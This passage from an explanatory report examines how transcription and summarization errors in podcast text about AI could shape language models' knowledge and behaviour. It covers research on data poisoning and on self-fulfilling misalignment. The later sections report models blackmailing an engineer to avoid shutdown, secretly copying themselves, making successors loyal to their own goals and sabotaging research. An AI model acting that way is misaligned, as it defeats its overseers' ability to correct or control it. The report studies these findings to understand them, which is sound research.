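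An odds ratio of 4.85 is a smaller difference than it sounds, because odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68% of the machine summaries would have one. The ratio ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison left out Claude, which had stayed closest to the originals in the test on abstracts.

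In a rougher comparison by Belem and colleagues, human-written news versions of scientific findings differed in certainty from the originals in 23.9% of cases, about half the rate for GPT-5.4 and a third of the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The journalists did not receive the same instructions as the models and may have known more about the research, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of using a machine.

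Neither comparison involved podcasts. Without a machine summary, many episodes would have only the show's own description, whose writer usually wants to attract listeners, and "Is AI lying to us?" does that better than "One small model made up its score in 12 of 100 runs".

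## What do models learn about AI research from flawed transcripts and summaries?

A language model mostly learns the version of a name or claim that appears most often in its training data. Scattered transcription errors should do little harm to well-known names, but they could make a model less reliable on terms that people mainly discuss on podcasts. Errors that repeatedly take the same form or skew the same way are a bigger risk. Nobody seems to have trained a model on machine-transcribed talk about AI and tested what it learned, so these conclusions rest on arithmetic and on experiments with other kinds of text.

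### Learning by frequency

Because training rewards good predictions, a model that sees the same context many times with different next words does best by matching their frequencies. If the word w follows the context in a fraction q(w) of cases, and the model gives it the probability p(w), the average loss is

loss = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

This is lowest when p(w) = q(w) for every word. A model trained on 90 instances of "softmax" and 10 of "softmap" in otherwise identical sentences should therefore give "softmap" a probability of about 10%.

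Real models don't match frequencies exactly, partly because few contexts repeat word for word. But frequency matters for facts as well as spellings. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of language model research, reports that a model's accuracy on a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in the pretraining data.

The damage that transcripts do to a name should therefore depend on how much other text mentions it. Suppose a corpus has C clean mentions of the name, all spelled correctly, and T mentions in machine transcripts with an entity recall of r. The share of mentions that are wrong is

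T(1 − r) / (C + T)

The next table applies this to two invented names. Its recall figures are the best and worst results for AI terms in Alibaba's test when the software had no list of terms to work from.

| | Famous name | Niche term |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mentions | 10,000 | 20 |
| Transcript mentions | 1,000 | 200 |
| Entity recall | 88% | 44% |
| Correct mentions in total | 10,880 | 108 |
| Wrong mentions | 120 | 112 |
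| Share wrong | 1.1% | 50.9% |

The two terms have almost the same number of wrong mentions, but the famous name has a hundred times as many correct ones. If the two recall figures were swapped, the famous name would be wrong in 5.1% of mentions and the niche term in 10.9%. Even with the best software, the niche term would be worse off because it appears in less clean text.

The calculation slightly overstates the share of wrong names, because it counts omitted names as wrong ones. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, 43% of Whisper's errors on technical terms were omissions. At that rate, 48 of the niche term's 112 errors would be omissions, and about 37% of the remaining mentions would be wrong.

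### Scattered errors and repeated ones

Even when a term is wrong in half of its mentions, the correct spelling can be much more common than any single error. If the 112 errors take eight forms with 14 mentions each, the correct form is nearly eight times as common as any of them. A model that always writes the most probable word would then get the term right, but one that picks words in proportion to their probability would still get it wrong about half the time.

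In this example, a single wrong form would have to account for at least 109 of the 112 errors to overtake the correct one. If recall were 30% instead of 44%, 58% of the errors would be enough.

Nobody has measured how consistently transcription systems render the same AI term. Some errors vary, as when one system wrote both "Bevan" and "Devin" for Devon Ashby's first name. But "to simple" sounds so much like "TuSimple" that many systems might write it.

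In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the effects of random and consistent errors in training data. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one corpus, while in another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

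Krestnikov then measured how much probability the models gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for it and every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed consistent false rules. The second score was slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. The difference between random and consistent errors also held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

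The effect was larger when the models had to write out their own solutions to test problems. The 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of them after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. Part of this gap arises because random errors spread the remaining probability over many different wrong answers, so the correct answer can rank first without becoming more probable.

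Vote-splitting should work for names too. The extra nine points above 50% may not carry over, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and calculate an answer, but it has no rule for working out how someone spelled a dataset's name.

The model also preferred consistent errors more often as they became more common. When 60% of the solutions followed a false rule, the model preferred the false version in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, it preferred the false version in 90% of them. The one exception to the general pattern was a consistent rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. The model slightly preferred the correct version in that case, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

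A model can learn an error that varies from one example to the next. In another experiment, Krestnikov varied the wrong answers according to digits in the problem. When the wrong answer depended on one visible digit, a model with 474 million parameters gave the correct answer 65% of the combined probability of the correct and wrong answers. When it depended on the sum of three digits, which is harder to learn, the correct answer got 92%. By analogy, a model might learn that one show's transcripts always misspell a guest's name the same way.

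Of these experiments, Krestnikov's is the most similar to training on misheard names. It used one fixed list to replace names throughout 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models were then trained on an equal mix of original and altered text. Given the original and altered versions of new paragraphs, they preferred the original in only 46 to 49% of cases, so they had learned the false names about as well as the real ones.

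Speech recognition offers another comparison. In *From Weak Labels to Strong Results*, Attia, Demszky and colleagues (2025) trained a speech recogniser on TED talk transcripts that they had deliberately damaged. When half of the sentences had about a fifth of their words replaced with sound-alikes or misspellings, and a few others dropped or repeated, the recogniser's word error rate rose only from 7.4% to 7.9%. When every word in half of the sentences was misspelled or missing, it rose to 46.7%.

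Scattered errors therefore did almost no harm, even at a rate well above that of current ASR systems. But the speech recogniser could also learn from the audio. A language model has only other text to learn the correct version from, and for a new term there may be very little of it.

### Errors that lean one way

Repetition across many recordings helps offset random errors in claims as well as names. If ten podcasts discuss the same experiment and the software turns "did" into "didn't" in one transcript, the other nine still have the correct result. If a finding comes up in only one interview, no other transcripts can offset an error.

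Training a model on many summaries of the same experiment doesn't do much to correct the distortions that summarizers add, because they tend to err in the same direction, making findings sound broader and more certain. Several of ten summaries may overstate the same claim, even if no site copied another.

A model trained on many such summaries would probably learn a picture of AI research in which results are more general and more settled than the researchers said. This is an inference from how summarizers behave. The size of the effect would depend on how many of these summaries are in the training data, which nobody has counted.

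### Facts under the wrong name

A wrong name also attaches facts to the wrong subject. Suppose a speaker explains what METS-CoV contains, and the software writes "MassCov" throughout. A model trained on the transcript may learn the explanation as information about MassCov and be no better at answering questions about METS-CoV.

If the software writes "to simple" instead of TuSimple, the model has no name, not even a wrong one, to connect the facts to. In the niche-term example, the 112 wrong mentions compete with the correct spelling and also take away about half of the model's chances to learn what the term means.

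When the wrong name belongs to another person or thing, a model can associate the facts with that person or thing instead. The transcript that turned the TuLane dataset into "Tulane" probably did no harm to the model's knowledge of Tulane University, because the training data contains a huge number of correct mentions of the university. The risk is greater for a little-known researcher. If the software credits her with someone else's experiment, that sentence could be a large part of what the training data contains about her.

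Someone reading a whole transcript could often work out the correct name, especially if the software spelled it correctly once. A capable language model might do the same with the transcript in its prompt, but models may not make such connections during training. *Language Model Behavior* describes experiments in which models drew inferences from a fact in the prompt but not from the same kind of fact in their pretraining data. For instance, seeing "A robin is a bird" in pretraining didn't make "Robins can fly" more probable. The survey covers older models, and nobody seems to have tested this with misheard names.

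### Does unreliable text count for less?

The arithmetic so far counts every mention equally, but a model can do better by learning that some errors occur mainly in one kind of text. In the niche-term example, all 20 mentions in clean text are correct, compared with 88 of the 200 in transcripts. A model that could perfectly distinguish clean text from transcripts would spell the term correctly in an essay but often misspell it when continuing a raw transcript.

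Polishing the transcripts weakens this protection. If a language model tidies half of the transcripts to look like edited prose but leaves the names unchanged, the text that looks edited then has 120 mentions of the term, of which 56 (47%) are wrong.

There is evidence that models learn more from some kinds of text than from others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, for example one in well-spelled text and one in text with errors such as "hiyer edukashun". A score of 50% would mean the model had no preference between the two sets.

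| Preferred text | Alternative | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% | 53.3% |
| Newspaper style | Social media style | 60.7% | 77.3% |

The preference for good spelling was mild, although the misspellings were much cruder than those in most machine transcripts. The preference for newspaper style was stronger in larger versions of Pythia. If the same holds in pretraining, a raw transcript would influence a model slightly less than an article would, while a summary in a confident, journalistic style would influence it about as much as the article.

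Li and colleagues think that models favour styles that usually agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added training text that supported the facts in novel-style biographies nine times as often as the facts in newspaper-style ones. The model, which usually favoured the newspaper style, then favoured the novel style.

Models can also learn which named sources are more reliable. For *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained models on conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots from sources such as "TechNews", along with examples of how some of the chatbots behaved. The examples agreed with one source more often than the other. When asked about chatbots that had no examples, the models gave the more reliable source's answer. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports a similar effect with tags that marked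 reliable and unreliable definitions.

A website full of garbled summaries might lose influence in this way, but only if the training data shows where each page came from and contains enough other text on the same subject to contradict the errors. Both conditions are least likely to hold for a new topic.

By contrast, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on synthetic documents that supported a false fact and found that the documents' apparent credibility mattered little, while consistency and direct statements of the fact mattered more. The two results may be compatible, since Li and colleagues gave both versions equal support, while Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents that all agreed.

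Something similar happens when the conflicting texts are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less preferred source could reverse this preference. If training works the same way, several summaries of one podcast could outweigh a single careful article.

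### Junk that crowds out facts

Bad text that contradicts nothing can still do harm by using up training time and space in the model. The best measurements come from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which used invented biographies to count how many facts a model stored per parameter.

In one experiment, only an eighth of the training text consisted of useful biographies. The rest was junk biographies of so many other people that the same one rarely appeared twice. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the model stored as little as a twentieth of what it had stored after 100 appearances without junk. When each useful fact appeared 300 times alongside the junk, the model still stored only a third as much as it had after 100 appearances without it.

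When the junk seven-eighths of the text repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the model stored as many useful facts as it did without the junk. This is mildly reassuring about hallucinated phrases such as "thanks for watching", which are repetitive. One-off misspellings are more like the random biographies, because each is a new string from which the model learns nothing useful about the rest.

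A special marker at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned to prioritize the marked text without being told what the marker meant. This again suggests that models can use signs of quality when the text contains them.

Transcripts make up less than 1% of the best-documented corpora, so they can't crowd out other text to nearly this extent. They could still dilute the much smaller body of text about one new method if most of that text comes from podcasts.

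### How much false text changes an answer?

Language models can learn a false fact from documents that all repeat the same error. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued the training of eight models on deliberately false text that gave some countries the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital on 95.8 to 100% of direct questions. After 500, two of the smaller models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

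The false facts had less effect on decisions. In a game, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a city. Training on the false facts raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The rule can correct any single wrong answer, which partly explains the smaller effect.

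A model could also answer a direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. With 500 false statements, the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 games, but in 26 of those it still preferred the true capital when asked directly. Asking a model to define an AI method is therefore not enough to show whether transcripts have damaged its knowledge of that method.

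Tian and Rizoiu also ran a test with real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced some kind of legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from the false posts, mixed with other text, then asked it to write summaries and briefings about the fires.

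| Training text | Answers that mention arson arrests (of 36) |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 |
| Corrected posts | 3 |
| Neutral text | 1 |

The models often retained the story of the arrests even when they lost the false number. In a follow-up, models trained on text with the correct figure of 24 still produced the claim when the wording about arrests was misleading. This is worrying for summaries of AI research, because a model might lose the detail that something happened in "12 of 100 runs" and retain only the claim that language models make up their scores.

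The passages made up 1.76% of the text in that training run, and the effect ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers across repeated runs. In pretraining, a misheard claim from one podcast would be a far smaller share of the data and would appear among many other documents about AI.

How firmly a model holds a false claim also depends on the type of claim. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact. Obviously false claims, such as a new law of gravity, remained fragile when challenged. Plausible ones often held up under questioning and affected the model's answers to related problems, as did invented recent events, which nothing in the earlier training data contradicted. Many errors in transcripts and summaries are also plausible claims about recent work, but they don't have 40,000 documents supporting them.

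### Accidents and attacks

These experiments resemble deliberate data poisoning more than ordinary transcription errors. An attacker can choose one false claim, word it consistently and repeat it wherever crawlers are likely to find it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers can do this across the web through public comment sections. They also developed a method for estimating how much of the planted text survives crawling and filtering.

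Some attackers also add a trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave only when it appears in a prompt. Speech recognition software spreads its errors over thousands of subjects, with no target or trigger, and usually transcribes the same word correctly elsewhere.

Results from poisoning experiments therefore probably overstate the harm from a typical transcription error. They are more relevant when popular software always gets a term wrong in the same way, because a thousand identical mistakes have the same effect on training whether or not somebody planned them.

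### An error that models did learn

Language models have picked up at least one well-documented conversion error, although it began with scanned pages. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" refers to a laboratory technique that doesn't exist. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised them read across two columns and joined "vegetative" from one to "electron microscopy" from the other.

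The phrase reappeared decades later in papers by Iranian scientists, probably because of a separate translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. A Russian chemist who looks for problems in published research posted about the phrase in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

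To find out which models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently wrote "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers concluded from public information about the models' training data that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl.

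A handful of documents may therefore be enough for a model to learn a nonsense phrase, as long as little else competes with it. However, the test made the error especially likely because it used passages in which the phrase had appeared, so the models may just have been completing text they had memorised. The test doesn't show that they would recommend vegetative electron microscopy to someone who asked how to photograph a cell.

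The case is also unusual because the phrase is easy to search for. If a scanner had turned the name of one real technique into the name of another, nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

### What leaving speech out would cost

A developer could avoid all these errors by excluding transcripts from the training data. For the niche term, that would remove 112 wrong mentions, but also 88 of the 108 correct ones. If people had discussed the term only on podcasts, it would be missing from the data entirely. The data would also lack explanations that researchers give only in interviews, such as why they abandoned an experiment.

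The best evidence that transcribed speech can improve a model comes from teaching videos. *2.5 Years in Class* (2025) describes a training set made from 75,000 videos, containing more than 22,000 hours of lessons on subjects such as mathematics and physics. The researchers transcribed the speech with Whisper large-v3 and combined the transcripts with images and text from the screen. Models trained on this material did better on ScienceQA and MathVista, two tests that combine pictures with questions about science or mathematics.

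The researchers first discarded 53% of the videos they had found, including ones with too little information or too many transcription errors. The raw transcripts were much harder for a language model to predict than ordinary text, so a larger model rewrote them in more fluent language. Speech supplied about 259 million tokens and on-screen text about 500 million. The gains came from the dataset as a whole, so they don't show how much the speech contributed, or whether unfiltered podcasts would help a text-only model.

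Conversation may also contain less information per word than a lesson. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) trains a model that takes speech as input and answers in speech. The training data includes podcasts, because they are relatively clear recordings, and synthetic speech made from high-quality written text, to make up for the "low knowledge density" of natural speech.

The case for transcripts is strongest where written text is scarce, as it is for many African languages. In *From Speech to Text Corpora*, Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026) transcribed 45 hours of YouTube videos in Fongbe, spoken mainly in Benin, and Hausa, spoken across West Africa. Native speakers gave the Hausa transcripts an average rating of 57.4 out of 100 and the Fongbe transcripts 36.5. Names were a common source of errors in both languages.

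The Fongbe software had a word error rate of 9.5% on clean recordings of people reading aloud, but the raters found 20% of its YouTube transcripts acceptable. Adjovi and colleagues consider the Hausa transcripts usable with modest corrections, but they didn't train a language model on either set.

Talk about new AI research is briefly in a similar position, before anyone has written much about it. ASR systems are also least reliable on the new names and terms that a model most needs to learn from it. They usually transcribe the ordinary words around those terms better. If an interview transcript garbles the name of a method, a model may still learn how the method works and why its inventor thinks it failed, though it may not be able to connect any of this to the right name.

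## What do models learn about themselves?

Descriptions of AI in the training data can change how a model behaves when a prompt identifies it as an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to a small model's training data, which cut the rate at which it chose to act against its developers' intentions from 45% to 9%. Documents about badly behaved systems had smaller and less consistent effects. No experiment has tested transcripts or machine summaries separately, so we can only infer how their errors would affect a model's behaviour.

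### A self-fulfilling prophecy

After pretraining, a language model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. If the text begins "You are an AI assistant, and your developers are about to replace you", the model predicts what such an assistant would do next. It bases this prediction only on its training data, which includes software manuals and news reports but also novels in which a computer turns against its makers.

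AI safety researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. "Self-fulfilling misalignment" is misalignment that arises because the training data describes misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues take the term from a 2025 essay by Alexander Turner. They also credit essays by Joe Carlsmith and the pseudonymous writers Janus and nostalgebraist.

Some readers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control, told its creators that publishing it could help cause the problem it describes. In the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the creators explain the argument that if the internet is full of stories about evil superintelligences, a model might treat evil as the natural way to continue a text about becoming one. They aren't very concerned about this. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind,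 also calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

A simplified way to picture the mechanism is that the model mixes together the characters that fit the prompt:

P(action | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(action | character)

Suppose that, given the words "AI assistant", a model assigns 80% weight to a helpful assistant that secretly copies itself to another server in 5% of cases, and 20% weight to a film villain that does so in 80% of cases. The model then predicts secret copying with a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 20%. New training text could change this probability by making one character a better match for the prompt or changing what a character usually does.

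### Four diets of text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The baseline model's text was unfiltered. For the second model, they used a keyword filter that removed most documents about AI, along with many that only looked relevant, and repeated the remaining text to replace what was removed.

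The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. These documents described an AI in a high-stakes situation, which chose a misaligned action in one set and the aligned action in the other. They took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

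The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations as these questions. It based the other 1,503 on a textbook. These had no matching synthetic documents, so they test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

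The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. It includes extra models trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only during a final billion tokens of training after midtraining. For the last column, the prompt included "You are an AI assistant".

| Training text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
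| Unfiltered (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 47% |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 48% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 20% |
| Aligned AI added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 14% |

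The documents about aligned AI had by far the clearest effect. They worked almost as well on the textbook questions as on the others, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answers. Filtering also helped, which suggests that ordinary web text about AI makes misaligned answers more likely.

The evidence that documents about misaligned AI do harm is weaker. When the model had them throughout training, its score rose by only six points on the article questions and didn't change on the textbook ones.

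Position bias could also explain part of the gap between the baseline and the filtered model. The baseline had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. A model that answered at random would also score about 50%, which is close to the baseline's 45%. Neither can explain the scores of 60 to 74%, so documents about misaligned AI can make a model worse if they come late in training.

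### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The differences shrank, but the model whose earlier training included documents about aligned AI throughout still chose the misaligned answer much less often than the baseline. When the prompt called the model "helpful, honest, and harmless", it chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline.

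Surprisingly, the model given documents about misaligned AI throughout training ended at 27%, well below the baseline's 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has had plenty of early examples of it. Models given the same kind of documents only late in training ended above the baseline.

The researchers can't fully explain this pattern. The model whose training data included misaligned documents throughout improved sharply early in midtraining, although the share of those documents hadn't changed.

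Post-training might matter more in a commercial model. The safety examples in this experiment mostly covered harmful requests from users, while the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Olmo 2, an open model of similar size with its own post-training, chose the misaligned answer to 13% of the article questions. That is about as low as the best model in the experiment, even though Olmo 2 was not trained on any of the special documents.

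### How far the results reach

Choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well during a long task. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time, so the test can hardly distinguish between current commercial models. A 6.9-billion-parameter model is also far smaller than those models.

The researchers trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. A 36-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but a six-point gap might be.

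The protection from documents about aligned AI also had limits. When the researchers fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

The form of the text seems to matter too. The researchers added fiction to midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to give characters such as Huckleberry Finn a loyal AI companion. These stories helped much less than the synthetic documents. One possible reason is that most of a novel is plot and scenery, while the synthetic documents were short, dense accounts of what an AI did. The synthetic documents were also much closer to the test questions.

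### Where speech comes in

In the experiment, 24 of the 136 source documents for the article questions were podcast transcripts, 14 from *80,000 Hours* and 10 from Dwarkesh Patel's show. These transcripts provided situations for the test and were not used as training text. Some of the synthetic documents were lecture transcripts, but language models wrote them, so they had no speech recognition errors. No model's added text about AI consisted only of transcripts.

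Real transcripts also appeared in the midtraining data. Tice and colleagues print part of one that their filter flagged, from a podcast hosted by Jordan Harbinger. Harbinger's name appears before an advert for a free networking course. After the advert, the transcript has time codes but no names, so the guest's next remark, a prediction of "genocidal conflict" between humans and another intelligent species, isn't attributed to anyone.

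The researchers describe this passage as being about conflict between humans and AI. They may be right, but the printed extract never mentions AI, so a model trained on it would have to infer that AI is involved. The document ends with a reading comprehension question about the name of the networking course.

### Evidence from Claude

Anthropic has since found similar effects in much larger models. In its earlier tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models did this. They concluded that the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, hadn't prepared the models to act on their own, and that in an unfamiliar situation the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI.

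One piece of evidence comes from an experiment that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Within the mixture of characters, the name "Claude" seems to give more weight to the one that safety training shaped. However, sabotage remained common under either name.

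The researchers also trained a pretrained model further on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

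Fiction worked better for Kutasov and colleagues than for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's stories described how the AI reached its decisions, and Anthropic's models were probably better at applying a lesson from one situation to another. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories mattered.

Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also helped in chat training. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant didn't take the unethical option reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

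These examples closely resembled the test, and training on such examples can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike its training. Training on examples of Claude advising people on their own ethical dilemmas generalized better.

This success may not be typical. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Text about AI can evidently influence a model, but it is hard to predict in which contexts.

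### Hidden and temporary effects

A model's pretraining can affect how it responds to later training even when tests show no difference at first. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of a one-billion-parameter model different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the copies were about equally likely to refuse harmful requests. A further round of identical training then reduced the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the copy that had finished pretraining on web text and by 24 points in the copy that had finished on safety text.

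The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. Another copy of the model, whose training ended with general prose about how AI should behave, gained little or no protection. Much of the talk on AI podcasts is probably closer to this prose than to worked examples like those in the safety text. The safety text also had to come last in training, and its effect nearly vanished when it made up a very small fraction of the earlier training.

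In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model spec, which sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Two models given the same fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents described.

Other effects fade quickly with further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on documents that linked being a helpful, honest and harmless AI to compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer examples. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

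By contrast, the differences that Tice and colleagues found survived more than 700 million tokens of extra training on multiple-choice questions and computer code. The amount of text may explain this, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about five million tokens of documents and Tice and colleagues used a thousand times as many.

### Mistaken identity

A developer collects most of a model's pretraining data before the model exists, so the data contains plenty of text about older models and competitors but little or nothing about the new one. The new model has to learn its name and character later.

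A language model could learn the wrong name for itself from its training data. If most of the AI assistants in that data introduce themselves as ChatGPT, a model with no other training would tend to do the same, whoever built it. Podcast transcripts could strengthen this tendency when a host reads a chatbot's answer aloud. These are inferences from how language models predict text. Post-training can teach the model the right name.

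Even a model that has learned Claude's name and accurate information about Claude may not fully apply that information to itself. After training models on Claude's constitution, Kutasov and colleagues asked them some questions in two forms, one about what Claude thinks and one about what "you" think. The answers differed, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

A model can also take on an identity that its training text never names. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, the AI researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on facts about one person's tastes, such as a favourite soup and composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him. Someone checking the training data would have seen nothing that looked dangerous.

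The model was deliberately fine-tuned on facts that all pointed to one person, so a few stray remarks in a huge corpus are unlikely to have the same effect. But the result shows that a model can build a description of itself from clues, and that removing a name doesn't always hide the identity.

### What conversion errors could change

Transcription and summarization can change which character a passage is about and what that character does, the two things that matter in the mixture of characters. The examples below are invented, and the last column is inference.

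| Error | In the recording | In the training text | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard model name | "Claude refused to copy itself." | cloud refused to copy itself | Weaker link to Claude |
| Model name replaced by a category | "Our small model hid its score." | AI models hide their scores. | Bad example applies to more models |
| Lost speaker label | Host, playing the model: "I'd copy myself before they switched me off." | I'd copy myself before they switched me off. | Could go either way |
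| Dropped qualification | "It considered blackmail, then told its supervisor instead." | The model considered blackmail. | Good example becomes a bad one |

A misheard name would usually weaken whatever the text teaches about that model, good or bad. Kutasov and colleagues' test suggests that a model's own name can make it behave better, so accounts of good behaviour could be less effective without the name. But the rest of the transcript will often make clear that the subject is an AI, so the text may still work as a description of AI in general. The documents that Tice and colleagues used were about AI systems in general, and they had a large effect.

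Summarizers can do the same thing more fluently, because they tend to broaden findings. If a summary turns one small model's failure into a statement about "AI models", the failure becomes relevant to any model told in its prompt that it is an AI. This error could strengthen self-fulfilling misalignment.

The effect of **a lost speaker label** is harder to predict. Researchers often discuss what a model might do by speaking as if they were the model. With labels and the preceding question, "I'd copy myself" is clearly part of a thought experiment. In a short extract without them, it could pass for a researcher's prediction or even for something an AI said. Conversely, if a host reads out a chatbot's real answer and the label is lost, the words may seem to be the host's own, which would weaken their connection to AI.

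**A dropped qualification** is probably the most harmful of these errors. In many of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, the AI considers a misaligned action and rejects it. A summary that kept only the first half would turn the most helpful kind of document into a harmful one. Even an accurate summary might keep the good decision but leave out the reasons for it, and including reasons made a large difference in Kutasov and colleagues' chat training.

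Raw transcripts and summaries probably also differ in how strongly they influence a model. A transcript scatters a few remarks about AI behaviour among greetings, adverts and digressions, while a summary is more like the short, dense documents that had the most influence. Summarization could therefore increase a passage's influence while distorting its content.

The small amount of text should limit all these effects. If 2% of the Common Pile's YouTube transcripts were about AI, those transcripts on AI would make up about 0.01% of that project's training mixture, a hundredth of the share that Tice and colleagues used. Much of this text would be about business or programming rather than how AI systems behave, and only some of it would contain a relevant error.

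Timing should further limit the effects of transcription errors. Crawled transcripts mostly enter the data during pretraining, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment, text about misaligned AI did little harm unless it came late in training. After post-training, the model trained on such text throughout was better than the baseline. A transcript that makes AI sound worse than the speaker intended may therefore not harm the finished assistant.

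The risk is higher if a developer selects transcripts or summaries for midtraining. The same 2% would be 94 million tokens, and Kutasov and colleagues significantly reduced misbehaviour by adding only 14 million tokens of stories after pretraining. A developer is also more likely to select a tidy summary than the rambling transcript that contains the qualification the summary left out.

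## Do errors build up when machine-made media feed later models?

Errors can build up if each round of machine-made text is based on the previous round instead of the original source. New human text slows or stops this, and a machine transcript of people talking is still mostly new human text, despite its mistakes. Podcasts written by language models are a bigger concern than transcripts, and they may have made up more than a third of new podcast feeds in spring 2026.

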